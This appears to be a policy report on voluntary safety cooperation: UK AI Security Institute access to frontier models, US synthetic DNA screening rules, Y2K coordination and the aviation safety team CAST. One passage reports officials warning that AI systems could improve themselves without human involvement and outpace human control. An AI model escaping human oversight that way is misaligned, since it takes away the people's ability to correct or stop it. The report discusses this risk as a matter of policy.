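The British government responded to the autumn's events by promising UK AISI an extra £120 million on 24 October, along with £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. The institute's share is nearly two years' worth of its current funding, judging by WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, which compares its budget with the American centre's.

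Funding can make British testing more attractive to developers, who have less reason to share an unreleased system with testers who find nothing, but it can't secure access to a model that the US government wants to keep in the country. It also lets the institute hire enough specialists to test for hacking without taking any away from biology. That benefit depends on how managers use the money, and they faced strong pressure to focus on cyber risk. In the week of the announcement, organisations around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

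The Biosecurity Lab has its own budget, which gives biology some protection from this competition. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the lab access to advanced models, which gives Britain another route to them. But the lab's staff will not necessarily get versions without safeguards, or get models before release, and an American export order could cut them off just as easily.

On 29 November the institute's two directors wrote to Burnham about a different danger, the possibility that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Though "highly uncertain", they thought AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems, according to The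 Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

If the directors are right, seeing models early matters more than ever, because testing after release would come too late. Yet Burnham's response left access voluntary. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. His proposed principles include independent checks on how developers manage risk, but other governments have yet to accept them, and Trump has rejected international guardrails.

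The letter may also lead the institute to move staff from biological testing, which concerns misuse, to work on loss of control, a separate risk that now has the prime minister's attention.

### What a legal power would change

Labour, the governing party, promised in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It had introduced no bill by December 2025, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which proposes making UK AISI the regulator and banning the pursuit of superintelligence. Narayan said in August 2026 that he would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public. A month later, in a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

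Ministers did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it mostly concerns the targets of attacks. It will toughen the rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but these duties would not give the institute access to unreleased models.

Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, goes further in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, saying that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Such a law could require even a developer that was reluctant to share its models to submit each one for testing before selling it to British customers.

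The law would have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering that model in Britain and so had no British sales to lose by withholding it. The law could have applied to Fable 5.1, which shares the same underlying model, and British testers might have demanded a version without safeguards. But if the US government had forbidden Anthropic to provide one, the company would have had to break American law or leave the British market. Few American companies would defy the US government to keep their British customers.

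A duty to submit models could also worsen the relationship in ordinary times, if companies stopped volunteering anything beyond what the law required. A narrow law still seems worthwhile for models on general sale, where Britain has some bargaining power and the number of users makes misuse most likely. It should set a minimum and leave room for deeper voluntary cooperation. Ministers would be mistaken to present it as protection against another American request.

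### A role beyond early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who wrote in a personal capacity in November 2026, conclude from the interruption that UK AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted and should build up work that doesn't depend on it.

Part of the proposal concerns AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are safe and reliable. The institute already publishes Inspect, a free testing tool that several other national institutes use. With sustained government support, Inspect could become the industry standard. The institute could also help define what a company must be able to do before it tests AI for power stations or other critical infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service could certify the companies that qualify. Assurance firms would then have a more predictable market. The government has estimated that, with the right policies, the British assurance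 industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

They also want the institute to do more research on hard technical problems, such as how to verify what AI developers are doing and how to trace the actions of AI agents. Britain isn't one of the two AI superpowers, so other countries might trust its answers. They accept that a wider role would need a political decision and warn against spreading the technical staff too thinly.

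Some of this is already in demand. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

In the same Reuters report, Kendall said other governments had become interested because UK AISI had evaluated Anthropic's Mythos model and shown that it could exploit security weaknesses. This points to a weakness in the plan, because the institute's reputation depends on having seen models that others have not. If it permanently lost that access, its tool would still be useful, but its advice on the most advanced systems would gradually become no better than anyone else's.

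Without access to unreleased models, the AI Security Institute could still test open-weight models, which anyone can download without permission from Washington or a company. The institute found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On that measure, it would learn what a given level of capability means roughly half a year late. That delay may be tolerable for research on general trends, but testing so late is a poor way to prevent misuse, because by then the closed model has been in use for months and the testers have had no chance to help strengthen its safeguards. The gap may be different in biology.

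The strongest argument for continuing to rely on developers' goodwill is that it lasted through September. OpenAI kept cooperating at the height of the trouble, no developer is known to have ended its agreement, and the British government got the American request withdrawn within weeks. The developers have their own reasons to want capable testers, and they may have lobbied for Britain. But September was a mild test because Washington had made only a request, which it could easily drop. An export order that named British testers would be much harder to reverse, and the developers' goodwill would not help to reverse it.

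Britain would do well to put most of its effort into keeping access, while developing the wider role in case it loses that access. Keeping access now requires dealing with the US government as well as the companies. The two governments could agree on a maximum length for an American review, or they could return to testing at the same time, as their institutes did with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2024. Joint testing would remove the argument about who goes first and let American officials see what their British colleagues were learning. The obstacle is that the US centre no longer mentioned the British institute when it announced its new agreements in May 2026.

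## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have screened those orders under a shared voluntary protocol since 2009, long before any government tested an AI model for biological misuse. Governments have less to do here than in AI testing, because the companies check the orders themselves. The protocol has lasted through several changes of president and a long period in which officials did little about it, but it has never covered every company that sells DNA.

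### What a synthesis company checks

A researcher who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company as a text file and receive the DNA by post. The service speeds up medical research, but it could also help someone obtain parts of a dangerous pathogen without access to the pathogen itself.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, as Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Vaccine developers need to work with pathogen genes, so many flagged orders are presumably legitimate, and the decision takes time and scientific judgement.

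A screening database can only contain sequences that experts have already identified as dangerous. In 2017 Canadian researchers reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they bought from a company that screened its orders. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues use this case to argue for software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking it against a list.

Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so outside companies may not see what the customer is making.

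### The consortium and the first guidance

In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. A segment like this is generally harmless alone, but a skilled person might use it to help rebuild a virus. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American engineering-biology research consortium EBRC, says the episode drew considerable attention to screening.

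Three years later, five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC): Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies. They agreed to apply a common protocol to every synthetic gene they sold. In the founding press release, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, a GenScript executive said that real gains in biosecurity required companies to harmonise their practices. If each company had its own standard, a customer refused by one could try another.

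The US Department of Health and Human Services published its own voluntary guidance in 2010, recommending that providers screen sequences and customers. The department did not finalise a revision until 2023.

The consortium updated its protocol during those thirteen years, in 2017. IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Updates Screening Protocols for Synthetic DNA Products* (2018) presents the new version partly as a way for companies to comply with the government's guidance, which by then was more than seven years old. Official guidance can therefore help an industry even while officials neglect it, because it gives companies a common reference.

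The 2023 revision extended the guidance to more groups. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), explains that customers and resellers, as well as providers, should verify whoever receives a sequence of concern and keep records of the transfer. Under the guidance, makers of benchtop machines should also verify their buyers and identify sequences of concern before the machine produces them.

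### What "80 per cent of the market" means

The consortium's best-known claim is that its members cover about 80 per cent of the market. The figure dates from its founding, and even then reports described it differently. *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009) gave the five founders "an 80% share of the synthetic DNA market", while the trade publication GEN wrote that they produced 80 per cent of all synthesised genes. Genes are only part of the market, since many customers order much shorter pieces of DNA. Neither report explains who calculated the share or how.

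Even an accurate market share would be a poor measure of how hard it is to avoid screening. Suppose 50 companies sell genes, and the ten largest, which make 80% of the genes, belong to the consortium. The other 40 have made no promise to screen. A dishonest customer will look for a company that doesn't check orders, and its size hardly matters.

The figure could also understate how much screening happens, because some companies outside the consortium screen too. It doesn't measure how well companies screen, either. A company could run its software on every order and still miss dangerous sequences, or approve every flagged customer after a quick look.

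Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, including companies that sell benchtop machines. It also wants 90 per cent of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). Counting companies instead of sales gives small providers proper weight, and the tests would show whether the screening works.

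### The cost of being careful

Screening costs money, delays some orders, and occasionally forces a company to turn down a sale. A rival that doesn't screen avoids all three. The following example uses invented numbers.

Two companies each sell a gene for $200 that costs them $180 to make and deliver. One of them screens its orders. Its screening software costs $1 per order, and two orders in every hundred need a specialist's review at $150 each, which adds an average of $3 per order.

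| Per order | Company that screens | Company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $200 | $200 |
| Making and delivery | $180 | $180 |
| Screening | $4 | $0 |
| Profit | $16 | $20 |

Suppose two companies each charge $200 for a DNA order and earn $20 on it, until one starts spending $4 per order on screening. Screening costs that company 2 per cent of the price but a fifth of its profit. Its rival, which doesn't screen, could cut its price to $196, still earn $16 and win customers who have no reason to care about screening. If the company that screens matched the new price, its profit would fall to $12.

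Screening takes a larger share of the profit as DNA gets cheaper. If the price fell to $100 and the cost of making the gene to $90, the same $4 screening cost would be 40 per cent of the profit. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest that, as screening takes up more of companies' budgets, the government consider compensating them through tax refunds or subsidies.

Free software removes only part of the cost of screening. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists several free tools, including the Common Mechanism and SecureDNA. In the example, free software would save $1 of the $4, and the other $3 would still pay for people to review orders.

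### Tying screening to research money

The US government first tried to change these incentives through its research grants. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to release its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024. The framework presents screening as a targeted way to reduce the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology. It required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders. Companies had no legal duty to screen, but those that refused would lose these customers.

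This gave companies a commercial reason to screen, but the checks on them were weak because providers attested to their own compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that this had permitted "dangerous gaps", and it wanted outsiders to audit companies and test them with simulated orders. EBRC's recommendations, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025), also called for third-party assessment.

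By then the framework's future was in doubt. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, and on 5 May 2025 he signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed in early August with no replacement. In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to OSTP that, more than 400 days after the order, it was still unclear whether a new version existed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

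Companies could not easily tell which rules applied in the meantime. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) says Trump's order countermanded the funding requirements and left it unclear what would follow. But on 2 October 2026, Ram was still warning companies in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) that a federal standard would take effect on 13 October. It would require them to detect sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The guidance meant to explain how to do this had not been published.

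The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main changes:

- Federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
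- The screening system must pass tests by NIST, which will also maintain the list of sequences of concern.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy is much stronger than the framework it replaced, mainly because NIST will test suppliers instead of accepting their word. It takes full effect in October 2027. But it applies only to federally funded buyers, and a later president could revise it. NIST's duties also depend on funding, and its AI centre, CAISI, is already short of money.

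Experts interviewed by *Science* welcomed the policy with reservations, according to a Chinese account of the journal's report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but wasn't sure NIST would get the money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped companies would extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. Makers may offer to buy back or replace these machines but don't have to.

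### Repairing the screening software

In October 2025 a study in *Science* reported that, in computer-based tests, the software that companies use to screen DNA orders could miss some proteins redesigned with AI. The study did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, but publishing the details could have helped someone exploit the gap, so it mattered whether the gap was fixed first.

Microsoft, whose scientists led the study, alerted the US government and the makers of the screening software before publishing. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the software makers wrote and distributed fixes before the paper came out. Computer-security researchers handle software flaws much the same way.

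The repair went well for reasons that won't always apply. No law required anyone to cooperate, but the people who found the gap wanted to close it, and the software makers had a commercial interest in fixing their products. A fix to one widely used program can improve screening at many DNA companies at once, but it doesn't help at companies that don't screen orders, and it helps little at those that don't update their software.

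Software makers will have to fix their screening programs again. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues warned that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further fixes. Regular updates also need funding. The new federal policy gives part of the work to NIST, which will test screening systems for weaknesses as an attacker would.

### Why the companies kept screening

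The consortium could survive the quiet years because its members didn't need officials to supply anything secret or attend regular meetings. They had already paid for the software and trained the staff, and the government's guidance stayed in place even when nobody was revising it. An AI developer that wants its models tested against classified knowledge of weapons, however, needs officials to stay involved.

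Members also shared an interest in avoiding a disaster. If one company's DNA contributed to an attack, governments would probably impose severe restrictions on all of them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues make this argument for mandatory screening, but it applies to voluntary screening too. Leaving the consortium would also have been awkward, because a company would have had to explain to its customers why it no longer wanted to follow the protocol.

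These motives are plausible but undocumented. Staying in the consortium is also limited evidence of continued cooperation, because a company could remain a member while giving each flagged order less and less attention, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice. Gammack, who supports the consortium, calls its protocol useful but "largely an honor system".

### Why many now want a law

Gammack complains that responsible companies bear a cost that their competitors can avoid, while one careless company can undo everyone else's work. A law that applied to all sellers would remove most of the careless company's advantage. In the example above, both companies would pay the $4 and could pass it on to their customers. Many other companies agree with him. AEI found support for mandatory screening in its interviews with gene synthesis companies, and NTI reports that major American ones have endorsed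 legislation covering the whole US market.

AI also strengthens the case for a law, because better models could give more people the knowledge to misuse synthetic DNA. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, security experts and leaders of DNA companies in an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped to organise the letter and describes it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the signatories called this "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds".

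AI developers gave up little by signing. Screening would make it harder for someone who got dangerous advice from a model to act on it, and the DNA industry would pay for it. The developers may still be right to support this law, but their support is weak evidence that they would accept equally strict rules for themselves.

The DNA companies may also hold their position out of self-interest, since established companies often benefit from rules that they already follow and that newcomers would find expensive. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this kind of regulatory capture among the risks of screening policy. If certification cost $50,000 a year, a company with a million annual orders would pay five cents per order, while one with 10,000 would pay $5 per order, more than the whole cost of screening in the earlier example.

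AEI argues that uniform standards would prevent regulatory capture, and the availability of free screening tools supports its argument. A rule that accepted any system able to pass a public test would let small companies use free software, but one that required an expensive audit of every company would favour large ones.

Congress has two bipartisan bills to choose from. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. It would have the Commerce Department write regulations requiring providers to screen orders and customers (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026). The House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026).

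Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, and both face the same January deadline as the CAISI bills. The open letter had asked for action in the current session. NTI now proposes that sponsors combine the two bills and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress. A California bill, AB 1864, would set similar requirements within that state, but Gammack warns that customers could easily get around rules that vary by state.

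They could get around a national law too by ordering from abroad, unless the law also covered foreign companies that sell to American customers. Hopkins thinks such a law could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign companies would want to keep selling to Americans. It would have less effect on companies with no American customers, so other governments' rules matter as well. Britain issued its own voluntary guidance in 2024, and in 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of a Biotech Act.

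## The Year 2000 computer problem

To save memory, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Unless someone repaired them, they might produce wrong results or stop working on 1 January 2000. Everyone who worked on this problem, known as Y2K, knew the deadline years ahead, whereas nobody can say when DNA companies will be able to stop screening orders.

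Each company or agency had to repair its own systems, but a bank with working software still couldn't open if the electricity or the phones failed. This gave companies and governments a reason to help each other. The US government started slowly. In May 1997, only 21 per cent of the most important systems at the 24 main federal agencies were ready, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a lessons-learned report by the GAO, Congress's auditor.

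### The Council and its working groups

President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998 and chose John Koskinen, a former official at the White House budget office, to chair it. Koskinen wrote in *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (Government Executive, 2020) that he may have been the only person willing to take the job.

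The Council relied on persuasion. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) explains that new top-down regulation was impractical because time was short and information about readiness went out of date as soon as it was published. The Council instead set up more than 25 sector working groups, each led by at least one federal agency, and these worked with over 250 organisations. The Energy Department, for example, worked with the North American Electric Reliability Council to track the power industry's progress and address its concerns about privacy and competition.

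Industries also checked on one another. Telecommunications companies assessed the power companies, and banks assessed the telecommunications companies. By December 1999 the federal agencies reported that 99.9 per cent of their most important systems were ready.

### The Act of 1998

At first, many companies would not say how ready they were. They might be sued if they promised a product would work and it then failed, and admitting a fault would give their customers evidence against them. Competitors also worried that sharing information might break antitrust law, although the Justice Department said in 1998 that doing so to solve the problem did not by itself raise an antitrust issue.

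Congress responded with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), which Clinton signed on 19 October. It was a legal shield, meaning a rule that protects firms which share information from disclosure, lawsuits, antitrust claims or punishment. Its main protections were these:

- Someone suing over a false statement about readiness had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statement was important and that the firm knew it was false, meant to mislead or was reckless about the truth.
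- A plaintiff generally could not use a firm's written disclosure to prove that what it said was true, provided the firm had labelled it a "year 2000 readiness disclosure".
- A firm that passed on someone else's statement was generally safe if it said that it had not verified it.
- When an agency made a specially designated request for information, it had to keep the answers from the public and from third parties, and nobody could use them in a civil lawsuit without the firm's consent.
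- Competitors could work together on Y2K repairs and share information about them without breaking antitrust law, as long as they did not fix prices, divide up markets or organise a boycott.

Suppose a manufacturer writes to a power company that its model A controller passed testing and model B failed. If the power company sues over model B, it has to prove the fault with evidence other than the letter. If model A fails after all, the power company can't win damages for the mistaken letter unless the manufacturer lied or was reckless, but it can still sue over the failure under its contract or warranty.

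The Act therefore reduced the legal risk of talking about a faulty product, but not of selling one. It didn't stop regulators from enforcing the law, and it didn't protect sales pitches to consumers or, in securities cases, a company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress passed another law in July 1999 to limit lawsuits over the failures themselves.

The legal protections were temporary, and the antitrust exemption applied only to conduct before 14 July 2001. The law-journal article *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act* quotes the Senate Judiciary Committee as promising "limited liability protection for a limited time". Temporary protections are easier to pass because opponents know when they will end, but they suit a problem with a deadline much better than one without.

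### Whether companies disclosed more

Disclosure probably rose after the Act, but nobody appears to have counted the disclosures. GAO reports the Council's view that the Act "paved the way" for more openness. It cites as examples several large telecommunications companies that offered to share information with smaller ones, and power industry leaders who began regional conferences where local distributors discussed faults, tests and contingency plans. The head of a computer-industry association also said the Act let businesses work together more closely.

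These witnesses had wanted the Act to succeed, and other pressures grew as the deadline approached. Customers were asking questions, and the SEC took action against brokers who failed to report their readiness. The available baseline doesn't help much either. The special committee's first report to the U.S. Senate called the information that public companies disclosed in March 1998 "disappointingly low", but these were SEC disclosures, which the Act did little to protect.

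Fear of lawsuits persisted. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that most private organisations worldwide still withheld the details in their databases from outsiders because of liability, security or commercial secrecy. The Act may have made American firms more willing to share general statements and fixes than detailed test results.

### Watching the date change

In December 1998, about 120 countries sent delegates to a UN meeting on the problem, and Koskinen later told Congress that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened two months later under UN auspices, with money from the World Bank. By June 1999 more than 170 countries were taking part. The centre sent their coordinators a bulletin about every ten days, so countries that started late could copy methods that had worked elsewhere.

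In the United States, Clinton set up an Information Coordination Center (ICC) in 1999 to collect reports of failures. It trained more than 400 people across the states and territories. From 30 December to 3 January it operated around the clock with a staff of roughly 175 to 200, mainly federal officials. Eleven private organisations told the ICC how sectors such as electricity and telecommunications were doing. Each sector started at "green", and a serious incident would have changed its status to "yellow" or "red".

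Very little went wrong. The Pentagon temporarily could not process information from one satellite intelligence system, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Hundreds of other faults came to light, but most were minor and quickly fixed.

### Was the effort necessary?

The New Year passed quietly, which could mean either that the repairs had worked or that the danger had been exaggerated. In USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen argued that the repairs had prevented massive disruption. The Senate special committee also judged the effort justified. Koskinen and the committee had both helped lead that effort, so neither was neutral.

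Critics pointed out that countries that spent little did about as well as those that spent a lot. The International Y2K Cooperation Center replied with an index of spending adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country. The index still ran from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, so the number of automated systems can't explain the gap in spending.

The centre's better explanation is that repairs became much cheaper. In 1996 experts expected to pay $1 to $2 for each line of business software, but automated tools eventually cut this to a few cents. Late starters also learned from others which equipment was safe. This weakens the critics' comparison, because cheap repairs in one country depended partly on expensive work in another. Cheaper repairs don't explain everything, though, and some countries may have done well because they had little to fix.

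The critics had a stronger case about embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. By the end of 1999 testing had reduced the estimate to 0.001 per cent, or 10 failures per million chips instead of 20,000 or more. Much of the fear about power cuts was based on the higher estimate, though it took testing to show that it was wrong.

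The best evidence that the fault was real comes from organizations that didn't repair it. Medicare's contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from health-care providers that had not upgraded their systems. Shops that had not installed a free update to their payment software charged some customers twice. Such mistakes are easy to correct when most other systems work, but would have been much harder to correct if banks, insurers and suppliers had all made them in the same week.

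The repairs to financial and administrative systems were probably necessary, but some of the spending on embedded chips was probably excessive. A more precise answer would require comparing similar systems with and without repairs, which few people tried to do. In a study of the US Air Force's response, the National Academies report that surprisingly little analysis followed, partly because many people outside the computer field dismissed Y2K as a non-event or a hoax. Companies also had little reason to publicise their faults, so nobody knows how many there were.

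Defenders of biological testing for AI models would face a harder version of this dispute. If no attack occurs, they can't easily show that the testing helped, and there is no date after which everyone can agree that the danger has passed.

### Closing the bodies in 2000

The organisations that had led the work shut down within six months of the date change.

| Body | Began | Size | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
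| Senate special committee | April 1998 | 35 hearings | 29 February 2000 |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | February 1999 | Coordinators in more than 170 countries | 1 March 2000, as scheduled |
| President's Council | February 1998 | More than 25 working groups | Around the end of March 2000 |
| ICC | 1999 | 175 to 200 staff at the date change | End of June 2000 |

Some Year 2000 efforts continued after 1 January because some programs might not recognise 2000 as a leap year. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reports that the Council stayed open until the end of March, partly to watch for problems on 29 February. Louisiana's system for checking Medicaid eligibility failed for about ten hours that day.

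These bodies closed as planned when their work was complete. The Senate committee's charter set its end date, and the international centre announced its own in advance. Nobody had to decide that the work was finished, which is often the hardest decision for an organisation whose staff would lose their jobs.

The Senate committee reported the cost of preparations across government and business but gave no separate figure for running the Council or the ICC. It put federal spending at $8.34 billion, including some of the $3.35 billion in emergency money that Congress made available. The Commerce Department estimated that the whole country spent about $100 billion, but private estimates ranged from $134 billion to $225 billion. Coordination probably cost very little in comparison, since the ICC borrowed most of its staff from other agencies.

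### What remained

Agencies kept much of what they had built. According to Koskinen, no federal agency had a complete inventory of its computer systems before Y2K. Many had one afterwards, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development had reused its records for several other projects by the autumn of 2000. The State Department's contingency plans could apply to any computer failure. Nextgov's *Y2K lesson* (2000) reports that the ICC's reporting system, along with other hardware and software, went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

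Some personal contacts also survived. Federal and state computer officials informally agreed to keep cooperating, and the Energy Department expected its relationship with the power industry to be valuable in the future.

The agencies supplied these accounts themselves and GAO did not check them, so they need some caution. Only nine of the 24 main agencies gave GAO formal lists of lessons. The new plans were also not enough to make the government's systems secure. Recent audits had found significant security weaknesses at 24 of the largest agencies, including weak or missing plans for keeping services running. An inventory goes out of date each time someone installs a new system, so it stays useful only if someone has the job of updating it.

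GAO and the Senate committee both reported before the attacks of September 2001, so their reports can't show whether Y2K plans and contacts helped in the response. They plausibly did. During the date change, emergency managers in every state were on duty and in direct contact with FEMA at the same time, which had never happened before in anticipation of a single hazard. But whether anyone used those arrangements in 2001 remains an open question.

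### A finished job or a lost channel

The budget office defended the decision to move on. It told GAO that Y2K was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, which made it much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. It said an approach that had worked for Y2K might therefore not work for security. GAO had made a similar point in its October 1999 report, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, writing that protection against continuous hostile attacks would involve a much broader range of issues.

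Companies also have more reason to keep security weaknesses private than date faults, because hackers can learn from a published weakness. Companies that had posted Y2K advice on the web would have needed a more private way to discuss attacks, and they would no longer have had the pressure of a deadline.

The Senate committee warned that quickly dismantling successful Y2K programmes and dispersing their experts carried some risk, and it wanted the partnerships between government and industry to continue and grow. It published this advice on the day it disbanded, the same month that attackers disrupted several popular websites by flooding them with traffic. Fifteen agencies and nine congressional committees then shared responsibility for protecting critical systems.

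GAO also complained that the government had not sustained the focused leadership it had shown over Y2K. It asked Congress to consider creating a chief information officer for the whole federal government. The budget office objected that its own officials already had the necessary authority, but GAO doubted that they had the time.

Security officials tried to replace the lost channel. Richard Clarke, the White House official in charge of protecting infrastructure, told GAO's conference that he was taking the same kind of partnership approach, through centres where companies in one industry would share information about threats. By mid-June 2000 two centres existed, for finance and telecommunications, and officials expected several more by the end of the year. A bill in Congress would have created legal protections for computer security modelled on the 1998 Act, but Congress did not pass a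 broad law on sharing cyber-threat information until 2015.

The Council and the ICC had done their job, and keeping them open unchanged would have made little sense. But the government was wrong to let the working groups disband before most of their sectors had successor groups. A small permanent staff could have kept the contacts current at little cost, although companies might have stopped returning its calls after the deadline.

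## The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team

The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is a partnership of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies. The main Y2K bodies closed within six months of their deadline, but CAST continued after its 2007 deadline with a new target and is still active.

### The accidents of 1996

Two American airliners, ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800, crashed in 1996, killing 340 people in total, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007). On 22 August that year, President Clinton set up the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security under Vice President Al Gore. It delivered its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) the following February. According to GAO's *Aviation Safety and Security*, the commission's main safety recommendation was a national goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years.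 A separate commission ordered by Congress recommended the same cut in 1997.

The industry had its own reason to worry. The accident rate had fallen for decades but levelled off in the early 1990s, while airlines expected to fly twice as much within 15 to 20 years. According to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, airlines feared how the public would react to more crashes, even if each flight was as safe as before. GAO estimated that fatal airline accidents could rise from about six a year in the mid-1990s to nine by 2007.

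Many people scoffed at the 80 per cent goal. AviationPros' *U.S. on Pace to Cut Accidents by 80%* (2006) reports that people had plenty of ideas for improving safety but little agreement on which mattered most or who should pay. CAST, founded in 1997, gave the parties a way to settle these arguments with shared data.

CAST's industry members included Boeing, Airbus, airline associations and a pilots' union. The government members were NASA, the Defense Department and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. CAST works by consensus and voluntary commitments, so members could disagree about pay or airport fees and still agree on a safety measure.

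### From accident reports to safety measures

CAST's joint teams of specialists first studied groups of past accidents and identified the factors that had contributed to them. They then looked for measures that would make those factors less likely, ranked the measures by expected effect and cost, and asked the members to agree on a list. Companies and agencies carried out the agreed measures. CAST monitored how well the measures worked and changed them where necessary.

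One target was "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies an airworthy aircraft into the ground, often because they have lost track of their position or height. The Air Line Pilots Association's *Safer Skies* lists it alongside landing accidents, runway collisions and midair collisions. One remedy is equipment that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and warns the crew to climb, and another is better training.

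A simplified example with invented numbers shows how analysts might choose between warning equipment and training. Suppose ten airliners flew into terrain over a decade. The equipment costs $200 million and would have prevented eight of the crashes. Training costs $10 million and would have prevented three, including two that the equipment would also have prevented. Training prevents fewer crashes in total but more per dollar. Once airlines have the equipment, training prevents only one further crash, but its $10 million cost is still less than the $25 million per crash for the equipment. The team could sensibly recommend both.

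US rules now require airliners to carry terrain-warning equipment, so its spread did not depend on voluntary adoption alone. The overall fall in airline deaths is not enough to determine how much this equipment contributed. That would require comparing terrain crashes among similar aircraft with and without it.

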